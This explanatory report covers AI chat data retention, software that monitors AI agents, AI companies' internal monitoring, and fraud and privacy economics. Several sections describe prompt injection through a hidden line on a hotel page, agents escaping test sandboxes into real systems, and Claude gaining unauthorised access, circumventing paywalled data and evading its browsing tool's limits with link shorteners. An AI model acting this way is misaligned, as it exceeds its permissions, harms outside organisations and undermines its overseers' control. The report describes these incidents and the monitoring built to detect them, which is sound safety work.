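Anthropic reuses safety data for training. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes a clause in Anthropic's privacy policy that lets users opt out of having their chats train its models. If they opt out, Anthropic still uses chats flagged for safety review to improve its ability to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance AI safety research". An earlier version of the *Privacy Policy* described a narrower use, mainly improving detection and enforcement, including by training models for Anthropic's Trust and Safety team. Both versions keep the purpose close to safety, but safety research is a broad category. If a classifier flags a harmless chat by mistake, the user loses part of the opt-out and may never learn of the mistake.

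OpenAI lets ChatGPT users opt out of training and doesn't train on business data by default. Its European privacy policy, which differs from the version for users elsewhere, lists promoting OpenAI's own services as a use of personal data, but not advertising other companies' products. The policy also lets OpenAI transfer personal data to a successor in a merger or bankruptcy. The limits on training and advertising are therefore promises that a later owner might want to revise. Anthropic makes a stricter promise about the business data it keeps for 30 days, ruling out every purpose unrelated to safety.

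Courts can override a company's deletion rules. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times wanted them as evidence in its copyright case (Gross, 2026, *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*). OpenAI kept deleted and temporary chats from mid-May, and VentureBeat reported that this angered users who had believed their deleted chats were gone. The duty to save newly deleted chats ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep some of the chats it had already saved.

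Altman responded to the order by calling for an "AI privilege", which would protect conversations with a chatbot somewhat like those with a doctor or lawyer. Such a privilege could keep chats out of a copyright case that doesn't involve the users. It wouldn't necessarily have exempted OpenAI from having to report the Tumbler Ridge account, since therapists in California have both a privilege and a duty to protect. Customers with zero retention were better protected against the order, because a court can't make a company preserve text it never stored.

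## Software that monitors AI agents

A chatbot's log contains what a person typed and what the chatbot answered. An AI agent's log also contains whatever the agent accessed while it worked, such as emails, files, passwords and payment details. Some of this information comes from people who never chose to use an agent.

### Why an agent monitor reads more than antivirus software

Many companies protect their computers with endpoint detection and response software, which is similar to antivirus but more thorough. WithSecure says its product records file accesses, new processes, network connections, changes to the Windows registry and extracts of scripts, but not documents or their contents. Even so, each computer sends about 30 megabytes a day, or nearly 11 gigabytes a year.

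Security software can often detect a malicious program by its behavior, such as encrypting thousands of files. An AI agent is a legitimate program that its owner has allowed to act, but the danger may come from instructions hidden in an email or web page it reads. This attack is called prompt injection, and a monitor can't find the instructions without reading the same text.

Agents also hold powers that an attacker would want. Norton, an antivirus brand, points out that an agent may need login details to answer email, administrator rights to install software, a credit card to book a flight and its owner's electronic signature to sign a contract.

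### One trip, three monitors

Imagine Kari asks her agent to book flights and a hotel for a cousin's wedding in Lisbon, using the details in her inbox. The agent finds the invitation, a scan of her passport and a message from her brother, who is travelling with her and can't fly before the 12th because of an operation. It compares flights, logs in to an airline's website and pays with her card. On one hotel's page, an attacker has hidden an instruction for agents to email a copy of the guest's passport to an outside address, and the agent prepares to do so.

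| What the monitor can read | If it checks only proposed actions | If it reads the full record | If it watches network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kari's request | No | Yes | No |
| Her brother's message | Only if the agent copies it into an action | Yes | No |
| The passenger details and card number the agent enters | Yes | Yes | No |
| The hidden line on the hotel's page | No | Yes | No |
| The email with the passport attached | Yes | Yes | No |
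| The websites the agent contacts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column applies when the sites encrypt their traffic and the monitor can't decrypt it. An employer that manages the computer can often decrypt the traffic, and the monitor would then have access to much more.

Watching encrypted traffic is the least intrusive option, but it would miss the attack because the passport would leave through Kari's usual mail provider. A monitor that checks actions would detect a passport going to an unfamiliar address. But hotels sometimes ask for passport copies, so the monitor would have to block some legitimate emails or keep asking Kari to confirm. The full record shows that the instruction came from hidden text and not from her, but it also mentions her brother's operation, which has nothing to do with security.

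Gen, which owns Norton and Avast, makes a similar argument for its own products. It says software on the user's computer has access to the prompt history, the files an agent has already changed and the order of its actions. According to Gen, this context makes it possible to tell a legitimate file deletion from one a hijacked agent makes to hide what it has done.

Gen sells this kind of software, but research at OpenAI also suggests that monitors work better when they can read more. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In a March 2025 study, OpenAI found that a monitor with access to an agent's reasoning, actions and final outputs was very successful at flagging attempts to cheat on programming tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also concludes that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than reading only its actions and outputs.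 The gain may be smaller for Kari, because catching an attacker who hides text on a hotel's page is a different problem from catching a model that cheats on a test.

An agent's reasoning can also reveal more than the material it is based on. The agent might note that Kari's brother is probably seriously ill, or that she seems short of money, although nobody wrote either in an email.

A monitor could limit the harm by reading the full record on Kari's computer and sending out only the parts it needs to check elsewhere. Norton's product works roughly this way.

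### Gen's three agent products

In February, Gen (2026) launched the Agent Trust Hub, a free website where people or their agents can check a "skill", an add-on that gives an agent new abilities, before installing it. The user submits the skill's web address, and the scanner examines its instructions. The scanner doesn't need the user's mail or files, which makes it the least intrusive of the three products. The check is useful, since Gen reported malicious instructions in nearly 15% of the skills it had seen, but it wouldn't protect Kari from a hotel's web page.

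The announcement also quotes a Gen executive as saying the company had "already seen thousands of our own customers running OpenClaw instances". OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent. Gen doesn't explain how it counted these customers, but Norton's *Products Privacy Notice* allows Gen to collect the names and versions of applications on customers' computers, partly for cybersecurity research. Gen may therefore know that a customer uses an agent before the customer installs an agent monitor.

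In April, Gen (2026) released a test version of Norton AI Agent Protection, which is now called Safe AI and is part of the Norton 360 subscription. According to Norton's *FAQ*, the software checks each action before the agent carries it out, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. On Windows it can also search the pages and files an agent reads for hidden instructions, so it might catch the line on the hotel's page. Avast offers similar protection under its own name.

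The third product, VPN for Agents, followed at the end of April for a limited number of customers. It sends an agent's traffic through Norton's VPN infrastructure, separately from the owner's traffic, and can run connections through several countries at once. Customers need an access token but don't have to download anything. The service makes it harder for websites to track or locate the agent, but Gen, like any VPN company, can see which sites the traffic goes to. Because the agent has its own connection, a log would show its activity without the owner's browsing mixed in. Gen (2026) doesn't say in its launch announcement whether it keeps such logs.

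### What leaves the computer

Norton tells Safe AI users that "your prompts, files, and activity stay private and on your device", but it lists several exceptions further down the same page. The table compares these exceptions with the storage periods in Norton's privacy notice.

| Data | What Safe AI sends, according to the FAQ | Longest storage period in the privacy notice |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and source code | Nothing | None given |
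| File contents | Nothing | 36 months for files identified as possible malware |
| File paths | Nothing | 36 months |
| Web addresses the agent opens | The address | 36 months |
| Software packages the agent installs | A hash to a reputation service, and the name to public registries | None given |
| Plugins and tools | A fingerprint | None given |
| Safe AI version, operating system and type of agent | All three, at the start of each session | 50 months for the operating system version |

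The storage periods apply to Norton's desktop security products in general, including Norton 360. They probably apply to Safe AI too, but that part of the notice doesn't mention agent monitoring, and Norton doesn't confirm this. The two documents don't necessarily conflict over file paths, because Norton's ordinary antivirus may collect the paths even if Safe AI leaves them on the computer.

Safe AI runs on Gen's *Sage* engine, whose code is public. The open-source version of Sage sends Gen a report when it blocks an action, and the report can include the command, web address or file path involved. Norton's FAQ doesn't list such reports, so it is unclear whether Safe AI sends them too.

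Web addresses are probably the most sensitive data on the FAQ's list. After booking Kari's flight, the agent might open airline.example/manage?booking=X7KQ2M&name=Lind. On many airline sites, a booking code and a surname are enough to open a reservation. Google's standard phishing check would send only a few bytes of a hash, a scrambled version of that address. Norton mentions hashing for packages but not for web addresses, so its servers probably receive the full address.

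Users can decide whether the link check's added protection against known phishing sites is worth sending the link addresses. If they switch it off, the rules that run on their computer still work, even offline.

Norton also publishes the detection rules in a readable format, which partly answers Abelson and colleagues' objection that users can't inspect what a client-side scanner looks for. It is harder to check what happens on Norton's servers.

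### Could Gen's financial businesses use the data?

Gen also owns MoneyLion, which offers cash advances and helps people find loans, and LifeLock, which monitors credit files for signs of identity theft. Gen AI Foundry, the unit that helped develop the agent products, also works on what Gen calls "autonomous financial helpers". A lender could learn a good deal from the web addresses an agent visits. For example, an agent sorting someone's household bills might open a page about a missed mortgage payment or a debt advice service.

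Norton's notice lists warning users, blocking dangerous sites, improving detection and general cybersecurity research among the purposes for using web addresses and other security data. It doesn't list lending or credit decisions. The notice also allows Gen to use device data for "tracking account activity between internal company systems". Norton doesn't say whether those systems include MoneyLion's or LifeLock's.

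It is therefore unknown whether Gen's financial businesses are allowed to use data from agent monitoring, or whether Gen combines that data with those businesses' customer records. No public evidence shows that either happens. Avast's data sales through Jumpshot aren't evidence either way, because Jumpshot closed more than two years before Avast became part of Gen. Gen could settle much of the question by adding a sentence to the privacy notice that rules out such uses.

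The legal limits may also depend on the brand. The FTC's order bars Avast from selling browsing data from its own products for advertising. It is unclear whether, when an agent opens a page, that counts as browsing by the agent's owner.

### What OpenAI monitors internally

AI companies have an additional reason to monitor agents, because their staff use new models before anyone else and give them access to valuable code. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a system that reviewed employees' coding-agent sessions after the sessions ended. A language model looked for behaviour that didn't match what the employee wanted or that broke the company's security rules. It read the employee's messages as well as the agent's reasoning, actions and outputs, and sent suspicious cases to people for review.

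Since then OpenAI has added more layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, lists four automated ones:

1. Activation probes, which are typically small classifiers that read the numerical signals inside a model while it works.
2. A reviewer that is itself a language model.
3. An investigative agent.
4. An automated investigation.

People then decide how to respond. OpenAI says it aims to let them intervene before an incident escalates, which isn't always possible when the review comes after the session.

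Each layer probably uses more text than the one before. A probe can produce a score without storing any text, but an investigator needs to know what happened earlier in the session. Layering can therefore protect employees' privacy if most sessions never get past the first layer and OpenAI doesn't keep the full text of those sessions for other purposes.

OpenAI also monitors agents outside the company. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* covers both internal and customer use. For customers, this monitoring is in addition to the classifiers that already check ordinary chats.

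The results are also used in research. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes monitoring of internal use among the methods for measuring whether models behave as intended. This is close to the original purpose, but it means an employee's request for help with a bug may become research data.

### The incidents behind the monitoring

Some dangerous behaviour appears only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave a limited group of its staff a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways the pre-release tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests from what it had learned.

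The next day, 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests.

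That search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. In all four incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

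Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public internet addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as the first four.

This is a strong argument for keeping agents' records, because Anthropic could not have found the January incident in August if it had deleted these transcripts after 30 days. The search also shows how a company can limit how many transcripts get read. A mechanical scan for internet addresses ruled out 98% of them before a model reviewed any.

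In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of less serious behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal impact. It briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, which a company would struggle to do without a record of its agents' actions.

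These incidents are better evidence for monitoring AI companies' tests and internal work than for monitoring a private inbox. Test transcripts contain relatively little about anyone's private life, so a company can keep them for months with little harm to privacy. Keeping the full record of Kari's trip for seven months might also reveal an attack that everyone had missed, but it would preserve her passport details and her brother's medical news.

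### When the agent's log describes an employee

The logs of an AI agent used at work also contain information about the person using it. A programmer's log might show that she started at 10:40, asked 30 questions about basic database commands and told the agent to move a meeting because of an appointment at a fertility clinic. A security team needs little of this information, but her manager might be interested in all of it.

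Some products give managers this kind of view deliberately. Harness, which sells tools for software development, offers an agent that collects data on how developers work with AI. Managers can see metrics for every developer below them in the organisation. Developers can see their own only if an administrator gives them access, and they get no notifications while the agent runs normally. Harness designed this product to measure engineering work rather than to catch dangerous AI agents, so it isn't an example of function creep, but it shows what an employer could learn from similar data collected for security.

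Makers of workplace tools also differ in how much they collect. Grafana, which makes monitoring software, records messages and the instructions developers give an agent unchanged, unless the customer filters them first. Its ready-made integrations for coding agents collect only metadata by default. GitGuardian searches computers for exposed passwords and keys and sends only hashed versions of those it finds, but it also sends the computer's name and the username and display name of each local account. These details are enough to identify the employee, though a security team needs to know whose computer has a leaked key.

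False alarms are more serious at work than at home. If Safe AI wrongly stops an action on Kari's computer, she approves it and carries on. Suppose a company has 2,000 developers, each with an agent that takes 500 actions a day, and its monitor wrongly flags one action in 10,000. Reviewers would get 100 false alarms a day, and they might have to read part of a colleague's session to clear each one.

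SensiSec, a small Australian company, makes GuardPlane, which employers install to control what agents may do. SensiSec says it never receives data on the events GuardPlane records, which stays on the employee's computer or, if the employer chooses, goes to the employer's own server. This rules out a sale by the vendor, which was the problem at Avast, but an employee may worry more about her employer than about SensiSec. The employer can collect every event except those triggered by rules she writes for the agent herself. Those events never leave her computer.

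## Apple's limit on app tracking and its effect on fraud

Companies that check for fraud argue that they need shared data to recognise criminals, but criminals can use shared data too. The caller who nearly fooled Majik sounded convincing partly because he already knew Majik's name and address. Restricting the flow of personal data could therefore make people safer or less safe, depending on whether criminals or defenders lose more. In 2021 Apple abruptly restricted one such flow, which gave economists a chance to measure the effect on fraud.

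### What Apple changed

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that apps could once read without the user's permission. Suppose a weather app records a phone's movements, a shopping app stores its owner's name, and a loan app stores her debts. If all three send their records to a data broker with the same code attached, the broker can merge them into one profile.

On 26 April 2021 Apple began requiring apps to get the user's permission before reading the phone's advertising identifier, a rule it calls App Tracking Transparency. An app can't ask again after a refusal. By March 2022 only 17% of iPhone users had agreed. The rule didn't stop apps from collecting data about their own users, and it didn't apply to Android phones.

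Criminals buy data from brokers. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ideal Financial Solutions bought the bank details of people who had applied for payday loans and took money from their accounts. Another company, Epsilon, sold lists of financially vulnerable people to gangs running sweepstakes and psychic scams. These cases don't show that the criminals needed an advertising identifier, so it was unclear whether Apple's rule would affect fraud.

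### Comparing areas with more and fewer iPhones

Bian and colleagues studied complaints to the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, from about 22,000 zip codes between January 2019 and June 2022. They estimated the share of iPhones in each area by counting the iPhones and Android phones at local shops and banks, using data from SafeGraph, a company that tracks phones' locations. The average share was 46%. EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed an early version of the study but objected to its use of SafeGraph, which EFF has criticised for unethical data collection. EFF didn't think the use of SafeGraph made the results less credible.

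The method is called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, one area has 40% iPhones and 100 complaints a year, and another in the same county has 50% iPhones and 80 complaints. People in the second area may always have complained less, so this gap isn't evidence that the rule had an effect. After Apple's rule, complaints in the first area rise by half, to 150. Without the rule, complaints in the second area would be expected to rise by half too, to 120. If they reach only 113, the method attributes the shortfall of about 6% to the rule.

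The August 2025 version of the study reports nearly the same result. After the rule, an iPhone share ten percentage points higher was associated with 6.1% fewer complaints. Since 83% of iPhone users refused tracking, the researchers calculate that complaints would fall by 7.3% if another 10% of people refused it (6.1 ÷ 0.83). The gap appeared within two months and then grew. Complaints still rose overall because other causes were increasing them everywhere.

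If the rule worked by keeping data from criminals, complaints about misused data should have fallen the most. The researchers tested this with identity theft reports to the FTC. Reports containing words such as "fraud", "unauthorized" or "data breach" fell by 7.2%, while the others didn't change. Complaints about credit reports and debt collection also fell, but there was no clear change for student loans. This comparison is weaker because there were so few student loan complaints that the study could easily have missed a fall of the same size.

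### What the reduction is worth

To estimate the savings, Bian and colleagues used the FTC's Consumer Sentinel database, which covers many more kinds of fraud. There, a ten-point higher iPhone share went with only 1.1% fewer complaints that reported a loss. About half of American smartphones are iPhones, and consumers reported losses of roughly $6 billion in 2021. The researchers calculate:

0.011 × (50 ÷ 10) × 0.83 × $6 billion ≈ $274 million a year

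This is about 2% of the $12.5 billion in fraud losses Americans reported for 2024, or nearly 5% of the 2021 losses used in the calculation. The calculation also seems to count the refusal rate twice. The 1.1% comes from comparing areas by their share of iPhones, including those whose owners allowed tracking, so there is no need to multiply by 0.83. Without that step, the estimate is $330 million.

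Statistical uncertainty matters more than this correction. With the study's margin of error, the researchers' formula gives a 95% range from a drop in losses of about $580 million to a rise of about $40 million, so savings are likely but not certain.

Even the top of that range would leave most fraud in place. Reported losses rose to $15.9 billion in 2025, according to the FTC. About half of that, $7.9 billion, came from investment scams, with an average loss of over $10,000 (FTC testimony to Congress). Personal data may help scammers choose whom to approach, but they still have to persuade the victim to invest.

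### Broadband, breaches and stolen data

In 2016 the US Federal Communications Commission adopted rules that would have made internet providers ask before using or sharing customers' browsing histories. Congress repealed them in 2017, before they had fully taken effect. If less sharing reduces fraud, the repeal should have increased it, especially where providers collect a lot of data. Bian and colleagues found this pattern, with complaints rising by an extra 3.9 to 5.7% after the repeal where exposure to such providers was one standard deviation higher.

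This finding agrees with the Apple result but is weaker evidence. The researchers measured data collection partly from the privacy labels on providers' iPhone apps, which Apple introduced only in December 2020, more than three years after the repeal. When they counted the data in another way and compared areas within the same county, the effect shrank to about 2% and was no longer statistically significant. A breach at the credit bureau Equifax also set off a surge of complaints in the same year as the repeal, which makes the repeal's effect harder to isolate.

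The study then looks for signs that criminals had less data to work with after Apple's rule:

- **Breaches.** The monthly chance of a cyber incident fell by 4.9 percentage points at companies with an app, compared with companies without one. The average chance was 9.7%.
- **Forums.** On 38 cybercrime and extremist forums, posts about Apple devices fell by 34% relative to posts about drugs, weapons and other unrelated trades.
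- **Prices.** Data probably gathered from mobile apps became about 60% more expensive on dark web markets, relative to other listings.

The first result is almost implausibly large. Apple's rule didn't remove the customer records that banks already held, so it is hard to see why it would halve break-ins. Some other change at companies with apps may explain the drop.

The prices are only suggestive evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. They come from two snapshots, from 2020 and 2023, and much else could have changed in between. The researchers also counted most kinds of listing as mobile data, except a few such as education and office software. A stolen streaming account would count, although its price has little to do with advertising identifiers.

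They also found that complaints fell slightly more in places where banks' apps collected or shared more data. They again relied partly on privacy labels. According to Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store*, financial apps can leave some regulated data off these labels under certain conditions.

### How large is the effect?

iPhone owners tend to be richer and better educated than Android owners, so the two kinds of area might have drifted apart without Apple's rule. Complaints had followed similar trends in both before April 2021, which is reassuring. But the estimate changes a good deal with the method:

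| Version of the analysis | Fall in complaints for a roughly ten-point higher iPhone share |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6.1% |
| Adjusted for age and sex | 4.4% |
| Adjusted for income, education and unemployment | 3.4% |
| Without complaints about the three big credit bureaus | 4.1% |
| Adjusted for how readily different communities complain | 6.9% |
| Data extended to the end of 2024 | 10.0% |
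| All complaints in the FTC's wider database | 1.1% |

The researchers don't report an estimate that adjusts for the second and third rows together, and adjusting for both might reduce the estimate further. They see the 10% as a sign that the effect grew over time, but it could also reflect areas diverging for other reasons.

A rough check suggests that 6.1% is too high. Suppose the rule protects only people who refuse tracking, and iPhone and Android users would otherwise complain equally often. Raising the iPhone share from 46% to 56% then adds about eight protected people per hundred residents. For total complaints to fall by 6.1%, refusing tracking would have to prevent about 57% of a person's complaints. That is hard to believe because many complaints concern ordinary errors in credit files. For the 1.1% estimate from the wider database, refusing tracking would have to prevent only about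 13%. Both required reductions would be smaller if one person's refusal also protected others. The study's current abstract describes this privacy externality as harm that companies "may not fully internalize".

The pandemic is a less likely explanation. Fraudsters exploited relief payments, which might have mattered more in areas with fewer iPhones. But after adjusting for the payments and eligibility, the researchers still found an effect of 4.7 to 6.6%. They found no similar fall when they reran the analysis as if Apple's rule had begun in April or December 2020, when relief money went out.

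The possibility that criminals moved on to other victims is harder to rule out. If they turned from areas with many iPhones to areas with many Android phones, complaints would fall in the first and rise in the second, and comparing the two would exaggerate the benefit. The researchers found no sign that fraud shifted to Android users in the same area, but their tests provide little evidence about shifts between areas.

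The main estimate has also more than doubled since the June 2023 version, in which Bian, Pagel and Tang (2023) reported 2.63% fewer complaints for a ten-point higher iPhone share. They also estimated that less tracking cut the money lost in all FTC complaints by 4.7%, and by 40.1% in complaints about internet services and data security. The revised study uses better data from the FTC, where co-author Devesh Raval works, and no longer includes the 40.1% estimate. Changes this large are a reason not to rely on any single figure, although estimates often change as researchers improve a study.

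The evidence suggests that Apple's limit on app tracking reduced fraud modestly, probably by closer to the 1% found in the wider database than to 6%. Nothing in it suggests that limiting advertising data made people less safe.

### When domain owners' details disappeared

Security investigators say that Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, has by contrast made their work harder. Until 2018 anyone could usually look up who owned a web domain in a public directory called WHOIS, which listed the owner's name, address, email and phone number. An investigator looking into the parcel-fee phishing site from the earlier example could search for other domains with the same email address and block them before the criminal used them. Criminals often buy hundreds or thousands of domains at once, and even a false name could link those domains if the criminal gave it every time.

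In May 2018 ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, let registrars, the companies that sell domains, hide domain owners' contact details to comply with the GDPR. Registrars hid far more than the law required. Interisle's *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study* (2021) found that they had removed contact details for 57.3% of domains, although only about 11.5% may have belonged to individuals whom the GDPR protects. The directory did not identify the owners of 86.5% of domains, a figure that includes domains whose owners use privacy services, which existed long before the GDPR. *From WHOIS to WHOWAS*, by Lu, Liu and colleagues, also found that most large providers hid the details of owners outside Europe, according to an industry survey.

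That survey, reported in *ICANN, GDPR, and the WHOIS* (Weissinger, Piscitello and Wilson, 2021), asked 277 investigators and other users how the change had affected them. About two thirds said they had become worse at detecting malicious domains, and 94% said it was harder to connect domains with each other and with the people behind them. They could ask registrars for hidden details, but 61% of requests took more than a week to answer, and phishing does most of its damage in the first hours or days.

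The survey can't show that more people lost money. It reached perhaps 2,500 to 4,000 people, so only about one in ten replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Two industry groups that want better access to the data ran the survey. While 41% of respondents said they had become worse at detecting malicious activity in general, 25% said they had improved. Weissinger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the new rules caused the increase in abuse that many respondents reported.

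Neylon (2018), who works for the registrar Blacknight, commented on an earlier edition of the survey in *ICANN GDPR and WHOIS Users Survey*. He was wary of accepting investigators' complaints without seeing what they had asked for and how. Some requests may well deserve a refusal. In response to the later survey, ICANN (2021) said it had preserved the directory as far as possible while complying with the GDPR.

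ICANN has since tested a central system for requests. In two years it received just over 3,700, of which registrars approved 26% and denied 55%, according to ICANN (2026). Registrars could choose whether to join, and by the end those taking part managed only 46% of domains. In March ICANN (2026) sent an older plan for a permanent system back for revision. Its board wants a system that includes all registrars, sets a deadline for urgent requests and can verify that a request comes from the police. The test system will run until November 2027.

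### Milder ways to stop phishing domains

Some of the lost information is available elsewhere. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found registration dates for 62.4% of phishing domains in the official records and filled many of the gaps from other sources, such as archived lists of domains. Registration dates can show that someone bought 500 domains in the same minute, but not who bought them.

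Registrars could also make domains less attractive to criminals. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) studied about 28,000 domains that criminals had registered for phishing. Each dollar off the price was associated with 49% more malicious domains. Registrars that let customers' software open accounts or register domains automatically had five times as many. Strict registration requirements were associated with 63% fewer.

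These are correlations, and criminals can move elsewhere. Nosyk and colleagues cite an earlier study that found spammers switched to other domain endings after China's national registry raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10 and tightened its requirements. Still, limiting discounts and automated bulk purchases wouldn't require publishing a blogger's home address. Under the necessity test, registrars and lawmakers should consider such measures before reopening the whole directory.

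### Data for advertisers and data for defenders

According to an archived copy of Apple's *User Privacy and Data Use*, an app needs no permission to share data with a broker that uses it "solely for fraud detection, fraud prevention, or security purposes". A bank's app could therefore keep sending data to a fraud-checking company after April 2021. The old domain directory, by contrast, was open to everyone, so hiding domain owners' details took them away from investigators as well as from marketers and stalkers, and investigators then had to request them case by case.

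The Apple study is therefore evidence for restricting data sharing for advertising. It doesn't test the industry's claim that fraud would rise if people could opt out of pooled fraud scoring, because Apple didn't restrict that sharing. No study seems to have measured fraud before and after fraud checkers lost their data. The investigators' survey is the closest evidence, and it suggests that the industry's worry is reasonable.

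Apple's exception works as intended only if brokers use the data solely for fraud checks. A broker that holds the same person's data for both fraud checks and advertising could mix the two, and neither Apple nor the user could easily tell.

American banks are now sharing more data to prevent fraud. This Week in Fintech, a trade newsletter, describes updated US guidance that lets them exchange device identifiers, locations and even security camera footage as soon as they suspect fraud. A bank may send this data even to institutions that have never dealt with the customer. This should help them stop fraud, but every institution that keeps a copy gives criminals another place to steal it from.

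## How consent, prices and ownership change a firm's incentives

Experiments suggest that people's willingness to share data depends heavily on how they are asked, and the firm that wants the data usually decides how to ask. Most iPhone owners refused tracking once Apple made apps ask permission, yet millions of people install free VPNs whose privacy policies allow the company to sell their data. Some economists have concluded from choices like installing these VPNs that people don't value privacy much, despite what they tell pollsters, but those choices may partly reflect how the firms asked.

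### Two dollars for a name

In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein offered gift cards to women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, supposedly as thanks for filling in a survey. The options were an anonymous $10 card and a $12 card whose purchases the researchers would link to the shopper's name. Some women received one card and could then swap it for the other, while others chose between the two.

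| How the researchers made the offer | Share who took the anonymous card |
|---|---|
| Gave the anonymous $10 card, then offered a swap | 52.1% |
| Offered a choice, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Offered a choice, named card described first | 26.7% |
| Gave the named $12 card, then offered a swap | 9.7% |

The women were five times as likely to choose anonymity over an extra $2 if they already had anonymity. Under standard economic theory, about the same share of each of the four groups should have chosen it, because they all had the same two options and swapping took only seconds. Economists call this pattern the endowment effect, meaning that people want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it.

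The researchers also roughly estimated what anonymity was worth to the women, counting it as $2 for those who chose it and zero for the rest. The average was $1.04 among women who started with the anonymous card and 19 cents among those who started with the named one. The ratio is about 5.5, compared with an average of 2.9 in earlier studies of ordinary goods.

The study covered 349 women at one mall, and researchers, not a data broker, would see their purchases. A woman could also take the less private $12 card and buy only groceries with it. There is little sign that the women were this careful, since all eight recorded purchases at the lingerie chain Victoria's Secret were made with that card, but eight purchases are weak evidence.

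The company that offers a protective tool chooses its default, so it also influences how many people will seem to consent. Someone could conclude from the 9.7% alone that shoppers are indifferent to privacy, or from the 52.1% alone that they care about it. Acquisti and colleagues also suspect a vicious circle, in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less and give more of it away.

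### Paying for a guarantee

A more recent experiment seems to show that people will pay too much for privacy. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had 610 people shop on a simulated website. Each could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins or let an AI system personalise it, which raised its value to 35. Personalisation required sharing three personal details, and if these leaked, a seller's pricing algorithm would charge the participant 30 coins more in the next stage. A comparison group faced the same financial risk from a lottery instead of a leak.

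When participants knew that the risk was 30%, about half chose personalisation, whether they faced a leak or a lottery. Other participants knew only that the risk was between 10% and 50%. Of these, 56% chose personalisation when they faced a lottery, but only 42% did when a leak would expose their preferences and 34% when it would expose their age, gender and income range.

Participants then bid for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. The label was worth at most 15 coins, because anyone could avoid the risk by taking the standard basket, which was worth 15 coins less. People who had chosen personalisation bid 17.7 coins on average, and the others bid 13.6. Where the risk was known to be 30%, the expected loss was nine coins (0.3 × 30), but those who had chosen personalisation bid 17.3.

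In the mall, by contrast, nine out of ten women who had the named card wouldn't give up $2 for anonymity. Erlei and colleagues suggest three reasons why their results differ from those of older studies: the label removed the risk completely, the harm would come almost at once, and participants could easily calculate it. Nobody told the women at the mall what harm a named purchase record might do or gave them figures to calculate it.

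The overpayment is also less impressive than it sounds. Fifteen coins were worth 30 cents. Bidders paid a randomly drawn price of up to 30 coins, and only if it was no higher than their bid, so overbidding by a few coins cost little on average. The lottery group bid about as much as the others, which suggests that many people were paying for certainty and not specifically for privacy. Fifteen coins was also the middle of the permitted range, where people who are unsure may tend to bid.

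Still, the experiment suggests that a company with a believable guarantee could attract customers. But outside the laboratory, a dishonest company can make the same promise. Avast advertised protection from tracking while it supplied browsing histories to Jumpshot. Customers who can't tell the two kinds of company apart have little reason to pay more for the honest one.

### When a sister's data is enough

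Even people who are well informed and offered a neutral choice can decide only about their own data, which may reveal a lot about other people. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how this privacy externality can push the price of data far below the harm it does.

The basic example involves two people, and this version adds a story and dollar amounts. A company wants to predict the health of two sisters, Ida and Ruth, and would pay up to $10 for accurate information about each. Ida would give up her privacy for $5, but Ruth would want at least $30. If their health were unrelated, Ida would sell her data and Ruth would refuse, which is the best outcome for everyone.

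Now suppose the sisters are so alike that data about one reveals nearly everything about the other. If Ida sells, Ruth has almost nothing left to protect, so she might as well sell for a few cents. The same is true of Ida if Ruth sells, so neither can expect more than a few cents. The company gets information worth $20 for almost nothing, and the sisters lose privacy they valued at $35. Together, the sisters and the company are $15 worse off than if nobody had sold.

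If the sisters tried to hold out, the company could offer Ida slightly more than $5, which she would accept whatever Ruth did, and then buy Ruth's data for almost nothing.

Real people are less alike than this, so the price falls less. In the fuller model from *Too Much Data*, a person's data is a noisy measure of what the company wants to know. If the noise varies as much as the trait, the price at which both sisters sell is 18% lower when their traits have a correlation of 0.5 than when they are unrelated. It is 45% lower at a correlation of 0.8 and 67% lower if the sisters are exactly alike.

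The sale does the most damage when someone who cares little about privacy exposes someone who cares a lot. If Ruth had valued her privacy at less than $10, sharing would have produced a net gain, although the company would still have taken nearly all of it. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. They propose that an intermediary process Ida's data to remove the information it contains about Ruth. Ordinary anonymisation hides who supplied the data but doesn't remove what it reveals about others.

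The usual defence of protective tools, that people can opt out, is weaker when a company can learn about them from other people's data. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) shows that when very many consumers have similar tastes, a company learns almost as much without any one person's data as with it, so one person's refusal protects them very little.

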